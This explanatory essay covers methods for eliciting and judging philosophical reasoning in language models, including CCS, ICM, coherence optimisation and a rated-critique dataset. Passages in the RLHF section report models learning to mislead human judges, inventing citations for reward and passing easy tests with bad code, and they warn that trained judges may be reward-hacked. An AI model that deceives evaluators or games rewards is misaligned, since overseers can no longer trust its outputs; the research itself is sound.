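Burns and colleagues included four sets of ethics questions, on justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue and utilitarianism. Each has an answer key, so a student model's score measures only agreement with the key. The published graphs also identify the datasets by number instead of name, so readers can't tell how well the method worked on ethics.

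A student that corrects a small model's mistakes on such questions may be drawing on the many competent human answers it saw in pretraining. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results look better than they should. They offer one piece of evidence that a student doesn't always need such examples. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger vision model that had never seen a classification label in pretraining, and the student was considerably more accurate than AlexNet. However, this experiment still used a task that people can do easily.

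Researchers could make the test harder by using mathematical conjectures that were settled only after a model's pretraining data ended, so the model would have had no human answer to copy. Success would be good evidence that training on easier problems can carry a model beyond what people know, though the evidence would come from a subject where people agree on what counts as a proof.

Easy-to-hard generalisation may still help with parts of philosophy. People can reliably say whether a short argument is valid or whether an objection misstates the argument it responds to, and a model trained on these labels might learn to check much longer arguments. Developers could test this by comparing the model's verdicts on a few long arguments with those of philosophers paid to spend several days on each. Checking longer arguments would help less with Newcomb's problem, because its two main arguments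 are short.

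## Training a model on its own consistent judgements

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a pretrained model already represents without using any labels, even those from a weak supervisor. Without an answer key, developers need some other sign that an answer is right, and they usually use consistency. For example, "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals" can't both be true, so a developer who knows nothing about cats can still check that a model doesn't accept both.

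Training a model on its own consistent judgements is attractive for philosophy, where nobody has labels. How well it works depends on whether false answers can be just as consistent as true ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. CCS does not use the model's written answers or change its parameters.

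For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one text with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from the activations for each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that most of the remaining difference within each pair concerns truth.

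The probe then estimates the probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and the probability p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all questions:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence part requires one of the two probabilities to be near zero. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

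| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, or "yes". Swapping the two values gives 0.15, or "no", with the same loss. A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and reported the better score. They also describe a way to tell, in principle, which version is correct, using statements of the form "A and B".

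The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews, story endings and common-sense problems. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of these questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered examples in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. A model's activations can evidently contain a correct answer that its output doesn't give.

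### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Properties other than truth can also minimise this loss. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever the number is odd. Both parts of the loss would then be zero for every question. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that such a probe can be defined for any yes-or-no property of a question. Their proof doesn't show that training will find one of these probes. That depends on which property stands out most in the model's activations.

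In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could tell positive reviews from negative ones before the word was added, but its accuracy then fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

People's opinions are more common in real datasets than random words. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. They acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the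 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while classifying other texts well.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem, because a model probably represents what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The human simulator in the vault example would pass a consistency test as long as the people it imitates don't contradict themselves.

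### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than an absence of contradictions. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained model could guess from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each set of labels a score:

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-I$$

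The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the algorithm puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt and takes the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ. The term I counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of contradictory claims. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on a program's tests with writing correct code in the same way. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each contradictory pair counts twice toward I, as in their formula.

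| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label | Sum of logs | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Among the consistent sets, the one that fits the model's idea of harmlessness scores best. But labelling everything true scores higher still, because a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly. It works as follows:

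1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the existing ones. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the best score.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly decreases.
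4. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Accepting some worse labels early on helps the search escape a bad start. The search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 at the first step, and about a 17% chance after 2,500 steps.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to judge proposed solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and proposed answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca).

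| Task | CCS | Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because a model that repeated popular errors would have done badly, but people had already written down the corrections to those errors. Alpaca has no answer key apart from human opinion, so the researchers used the majority view of four people. The 68.0% therefore measures how well the model predicts what most people prefer.

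A better test of whether ICM can outperform human labellers was the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, compared with 79.7% for a model trained on ICM's labels and 80.5% for one trained on correct labels. The model evidently represented cues to the author's gender that people couldn't easily see, and ICM elicited this knowledge without human labels.

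Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. They used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on these labels, and used that model to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. They trained a second chatbot with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two chatbots scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, gave these scores, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

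ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because a pretrained model's idea of good poetry doesn't favor poems that mention it. For the same reason, ICM might never find a correct moral view that few people have considered. Human labels also produced a better reward model than ICM when the researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet and had 5,000 labels. The difference came largely from two difficult sets of questions on which most other reward models were close to guessing.

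### Testing the methods under harder conditions

In most of the datasets in these experiments, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Real problems may lack these convenient features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that lack each of them.

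They used Llama 3.1 8B for the first two tests described here and the 70-billion-parameter version for the test with unanswerable questions. The main methods were:

- CCS.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations for "yes" and "no" differ most.
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two things is larger and then applied to the harder task.
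- Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, sees its own labels in the prompt and relabels the examples over several rounds.

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because earlier work had found that the two methods produce similarly accurate labels and that bootstrapped prompting costs much less. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM.

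They also tried two improvements. A mixed method trained one probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions, in the hope that the easy questions would steer it away from irrelevant features. Ensembles combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random or PCA directions. One version added a probe's score if the probe agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and subtracted it otherwise. Another gave more weight to probes that did better on labelled easy questions.

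To test the effect of prominent features, the researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a distraction unrelated to correctness. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense altered it by less than 2.

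The researchers also used political statements labelled both for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked its leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

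A philosophical dataset could easily have the same problem. A probe trained on statements about justice might sort them by whether they sound left-wing, and the developer would have no answer key to check it against. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to prevent such mistakes by using a different normalisation, but Canavan and colleagues found that this made little difference when the prompt mentioned a professor's answer.

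The test of unbalanced training sets varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions from 0% to 100%. If every solution is correct, every text that calls its solution true is true, and every text that calls its solution false is false. Subtracting each group's average should therefore remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word. CCS and PCA got much worse when all the solutions were correct. Surprisingly, they did as well as or better than usual when all the solutions were wrong, although the same reasoning applies.

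### Mixing mathematics with political values

The test most relevant to philosophy mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. The researchers had another language model rewrite existing political statements to remove anything that could be objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

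They measured two things. One was the chance that a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The other was relative confidence. If G is the set of scores on mathematics and P the set of scores on politics, with means μ_G and μ_P, it is:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

The measure is high when scores on mathematics are spread widely and scores on politics cluster near the middle of them. These are invented examples:

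| Variance on mathematics | Variance on politics | Gap between means | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 32% |

In the second case, the method separates political claims as sharply as it separates right sums from wrong ones. In the third, it mainly detects whether a text is about mathematics or politics, which lowers the measure even though the political scores are close together.

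None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods, including the ensembles and mixed methods, reached 60%. Some had more than a 0.8 chance of ranking a correct mathematical solution above an incorrect one, but still failed to treat political claims differently. Bootstrapped prompting, for instance, ranked the solutions well but was overconfident about the political claims. CCS failed because it separated the texts by subject.

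Canavan and colleagues note that mixing arithmetic and political questions is unrealistic, and that the obvious difference between them caused some of the failures. A mixture of difficult and easy moral questions would be a more natural test. But the results show that a method's accuracy on questions with answers is a poor guide to whether its confidence is meaningful on questions without them. If a probe gave utilitarianism a 95% chance of being true, a developer could not rely on its accuracy in arithmetic to interpret that number.

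A probe trained with labels handled the mixture of mathematical and political claims much better, because the researchers gave it the correct answers to the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. A developer could do something similar for philosophy, since labelling a question as contested is much easier than answering it. This would discourage unjustified confidence, but a model could also learn to be undecided about every moral claim, including the claim that slavery is wrong. A score of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the model lacks evidence or the question has no answer.

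Ensembles and mixed methods sometimes did better than the others, but neither was reliable on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues didn't try methods that fine-tune the model, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on ICM's labels would do better. They warn that failures may go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful when people can't check the answers.

### Two consistent moral theories

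Suppose a developer collects 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an action is permissible. A utilitarian and a defender of strict rights, who never permits killing an innocent person as a means to an end, agree on most of them. But only the utilitarian permits pushing the hiker in the trolley problem.

A utilitarian theory and a rights-based theory can each answer all 100 questions without a contradiction, yet they can't both be right. A CCS probe that followed either theory would have a loss of zero. ICM would select the theory whose answers the model can predict better from one another, which may be a bad reason to choose it. If the model can predict each utilitarian answer from the other 99 with probability 0.95, the log probabilities add up to 100 ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1. If the probability is 0.90 for the rights-based answers, they add up to about −10.5, so ICM would select the utilitarian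 labels.

The utilitarian answers might be easier to predict because they follow from a simpler rule, or because the model has read more examples of utilitarian reasoning, but neither would make utilitarianism true. If the correct moral theory has many exceptions, its answers may be harder to predict from one another than those of a simple but false theory.

A stricter consistency test might require the same answer in cases that are alike in all morally relevant ways. But someone would have to decide which differences are relevant. A utilitarian thinks it doesn't matter in itself whether the victim dies as a means of stopping the boxcar or as a side effect of diverting it, while a defender of rights may think this is the most important fact about the case. A developer who built either view into the test would already have taken a side in that disagreement.

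### Coherence in human philosophy

Philosophers seeking reflective equilibrium also rely on coherence, without known correct answers to check against. If this is a reasonable way for a person to form moral views, it seems unfair to reject a similar procedure for a model just because other coherent views are possible.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the joint probability that a model assigns to them, computed by predicting each answer from the ones before it. ICM maximises a closely related quantity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reflective equilibrium describes where such a process might end.

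Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They reply that the process starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned a lot about the world. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat may fit with the same theorist's other claims, but it fits badly with what the model has learned about time zones and navigation. They leave open whether this knowledge is enough to pick out a single best set of answers.

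One of their experiments supports the reply for mathematics. GPT-5 wrote both honest and convincing but deliberately wrong solutions to groups of about five related problems. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, tended to give the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. But when the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. It isn't clear that this would work for mistakes a model makes without being asked to.

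Maximising coherence for too long can also lower accuracy. In another experiment, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to GSM8K problems in light of its other answers. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the end, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. That round typically came about halfway through, and the researchers needed correct answers to identify it.

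Ethics is a harder case because there are more ways to restore consistency, and consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. Qiu and colleagues argue that people came to recognise slavery as wrong partly because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. Anyone who noticed that conflict had to change something, but a slaveholder could also resolve it by denying that enslaved people had those rights, and many did.

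Their mathematical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either. It sets a lower limit on accuracy, which is higher when the pretrained model better approximates the source of the correct answers. For moral questions, a pretrained model closely approximates what people write, which may be quite different from the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can become useless when the new questions have little to do with the ones the model was given correct answers to.

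A person seeking reflective equilibrium usually trusts some judgements more than any theory, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. The judgements in a pretrained model come from millions of writers, and a search for coherence might settle on the views of any group of them. A developer could rule out many bad theories by fixing some answers in advance. However, a utilitarian and a defender of rights would both accept that torture for fun is wrong, so fixing that answer would not decide between them.

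Coherence is more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming answers. A developer could ask a model about the switch both before and after asking about the hiker. If the model called flipping the switch permissible in one order and wrong in the other, the developer would know without a label that at least one of the answers needed revising. Deciding which answer to keep would still require judging the arguments for each.

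## Rewarding good arguments instead of copied answers

When a model contradicts itself about the trolley problem, a developer has to judge the arguments for each answer to decide which one to keep. People can often judge an argument they couldn't have produced. Few readers would think of the example of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, but most can see that it is a problem for defining knowledge as justified true belief. If philosophy generally works this way, a developer could have a model write many arguments and reward the good ones, without anyone having to write an ideal answer or settle the question.

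### What a judge adds

RLHF depends on this gap between judging answers and producing them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to hard questions, and 100 of them are right. A person who couldn't answer the questions herself approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 90 of each. Half of the rewards then go to right answers, though only a tenth of the answers were right. Training on these rewards should make right answers more common, and the developer can repeat the process with the improved model.

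How much the developer gains depends heavily on the rate of false approvals, meaning the share of wrong answers that the judge approves:

| Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, so her approval is no evidence that an answer is right. Training can also raise the false approval rate, because the model gets the same reward for a wrong answer she doesn't catch as for a right one.

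### When approval rises and accuracy does not

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They typically gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared these verdicts with an answer key. The tasks were questions about long passages of text (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS).

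Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, models were no more accurate but were better at convincing people that their answers were right. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and by 18.3% on APPS. The researchers called this unintended sophistry because nobody had trained the models to deceive.

Later work casts doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Their longer write-up adds that the reward in the programming task came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem. A model trained on that reward might learn to pass easy tests with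 bad code, but that would be weak evidence about the effects of human approval.

The three critics accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in practice. The original experiments are poor evidence of how large the effect is, but the incentive doesn't depend on them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a simple case. People can tell whether an answer is well sourced only by looking up its sources, and developers collecting preferences usually skip that step because it is expensive. A model can then earn a high reward by inventing references. This is reward hacking, in which a model does well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to represent.

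Anyone with access to a library can expose an invented reference, but a subtle mistake in an argument about Newcomb's problem might get past every reader, even those with plenty of time. A developer who wants to reward good arguments therefore needs to know how reliably people can judge them.

### Rating critiques of an argument

Cooper and colleagues asked people to rate arguments about conceptual questions without asking them to answer the questions. They observe that few large philosophical debates have ended in agreement, yet people on both sides usually recognise the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also think an argument is easier to judge in context, because it matters what the other side has already said.

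Their dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, which are usually short texts defending some view. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers chose some of these because the best model judges disagreed about them, which made the dataset harder.

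Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people rated smaller numbers, for a total of 1,458 ratings. A short pair took about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
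| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the proportion by which it should reduce a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose the position is that Z has a 75% chance of being true, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance and either would establish Z. Refuting X would lower Z's chance to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Calculating Z's chance directly gives the same reduction, from 75% to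 62.5%.

Raters often disagreed about whether a critique made a strong point against a minor claim or a weak point against a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of the point's strength and the claim's importance.

The rubric, a written scoring guide, gives no credit for appeals to authority. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, a critique that consists only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0. To earn a reward, a model would therefore have to argue against dualism instead of repeating the majority view.

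### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to have a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

On this view, both premises are factual, since the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true. A moral conclusion follows from them.

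One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who rejects all moral claims could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique is that the second premise contains an "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on these scores without agreeing on whether there are any moral truths.

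Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the first critique an overall score of 0.9. It identified the first premise as a description of a belief, but still concluded that the premise contained a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and consider it typical, because the model reached its conclusion with little reasoning. Showing models a few rated examples beforehand prevented some such failures.

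The main scoring formula shows how costly this mistake was. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the human's and the model's scores, it is:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{loss}=\;&0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}}+0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}+0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}}\\&+0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}+0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}+0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}\end{aligned}$$

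Emery Cooper gave the critique 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness, and 1 for centrality. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for overall quality and strength, and 1 for correctness and centrality. They agreed on everything else, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, about three times the model's average loss. If the human gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula uses only the overall and clarity scores, because the others may mean little when the rater can't understand the critique.

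A second formula depends only on how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model reverses the human's order for two critiques, the loss is the difference between their human scores. If it ties them, the loss is half that difference, and if it agrees on the order, the loss is zero. Emery Cooper scored the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0 and 1. A model that scored them 0.9 and 0.95 would have no ranking loss despite badly overrating the first, while one that scored them 0.9 and 0.8 would have a loss of 1.

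### How far the raters agree

If people's ratings of arguments varied as much as their views on Newcomb's problem, the ratings would be little better than labels on conclusions. Cooper and colleagues measured how much raters agreed by treating Emery Cooper's first ratings as the standard and computing the main loss for three of the other raters. These raters can be compared with GPT-5, the best model they tested, on the same critiques.

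| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

They also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They were told to change a rating only in response to a reason, not merely because others disagreed.

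Before the discussion, a rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater. Afterwards, the difference was 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Some of this decrease is automatic, because each rater's final scores are part of the final average.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a position or critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. This is good evidence for rating arguments, because those raters would have given the conclusion opposite labels.

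Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Emery Cooper gave this critique an overall score of 0.35, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Whether the critique succeeds depends on how compelling a reader finds the comparison, and a longer discussion may not change that.

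All six raters were either project members or people thanked for their help, and the researchers acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. Agreement within such a small group can't rule out shared mistakes. It would be useful to have philosophers from several traditions rate the 52 critiques and compare their final averages with this group's.

### How well models judge

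In the 2025 tests, newer and larger models generally judged critiques better. These are some of the results on the two losses:

| Judge | Ranking loss | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

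GPT-5's ranking loss was a little under half that of random ratings, and the smallest GPT-4.1 model did no better than random. The confidence intervals on the ranking loss are about ±0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users might make more capable models worse judges of philosophy, but the ranking shows no sign of this. They also warn that recognising writing style could help a model guess a critique's score without judging the argument, because critiques written by models are mostly weak and long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

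Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and results for other models were similarly mixed. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

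However, the prompt asked every model to think step by step, whether or not the thinking mode was on, so the comparison shows that the thinking mode added little to ordinary written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post on the same dataset, compared written reasoning with almost none. In a small test, reasoning lowered the ranking loss from 0.065 to 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.108 to 0.100 for Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model.

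The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a model's score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human ratings.

The dataset makes up 60% of an index that also tests whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent and whether it can reason about decision problems that involve predictors or copies of itself. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly steadily since late 2024.

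The researchers estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on the dataset, because human ratings are noisy, and about 91 on the index. A model would lose points for reporting a flaw that every rater had missed. The score can show that a model is as good as these raters, but not that it is better.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the ratings. The model predicts a digit from 0 to 9 for each critique, and its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so the loss is small if the model is off by one and large if it is off by seven.

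According to the post, the researchers trained on ratings because experts would take much longer to write out an ideal chain of reasoning for every critique. This is direct evidence that judging work takes less time than producing it, although it doesn't show that people can judge work beyond their own ability.

On critiques it had not been trained on, the judge closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training helped further. On one split of the data, the ranking loss fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the training set and 0.053 after twelve.

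Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the original model gave very high scores to many critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the bad critiques | Number | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have scored critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good argument. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because other model judges had helped choose the model-written critiques in the dataset. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised the original phrasing. It could still rely on something that rewording doesn't change, such as the kinds of objection the expert tends to like.

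A judge of this kind could provide the reward for training another model to write arguments. In the post, the researchers describe this as a natural next step that they had not yet tried, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem.

The untrained judge gave 29% of the bad model-written critiques a score of at least 0.9. At that rate, if a model wrote ten bad critiques and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one would score that high is 1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 97%. The trained judge gave none of the 58 such a score, but that result is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. Even at 1%, a model that made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and reinforcement learning would then make critiques like the successful one more common.

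### Rubrics and written principles as rewards

Developers can also turn a rubric into a reward without collecting many ratings. They list what a good answer should do, give each criterion a weight, and have a second model grade each answer against the list. For an answer about Newcomb's problem, the criteria might be to state the opposing argument fairly (3 points), identify the premise the answer rejects (2 points), give a reason for rejecting that premise (4 points), and avoid appeals to authority (1 point). An answer that does everything except give a reason would earn 6 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.6.

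Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure to test how well models argue. One model writes a new critique of a position. A second model rates it after reading the rubric and existing critiques of that position with their human ratings. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but that model had human ratings to guide it, which it wouldn't have on a new question.

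A rubric makes it easier to see what a grader is rewarding, but it doesn't prevent the grader from making mistakes. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument on all seven dimensions, and it gave high scores for strength, correctness and overall quality because it had wrongly accepted that the first premise contains an "ought". Averaging these three scores couldn't correct the mistake, because all three were based on it.

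Written principles can be more general than a rubric. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two replies and chooses the one that better fits a principle, such as avoiding harm. A reward model then learns from many of these choices, as it would from human preferences in RLHF. People have to write the principles, but they don't have to judge each pair of replies.

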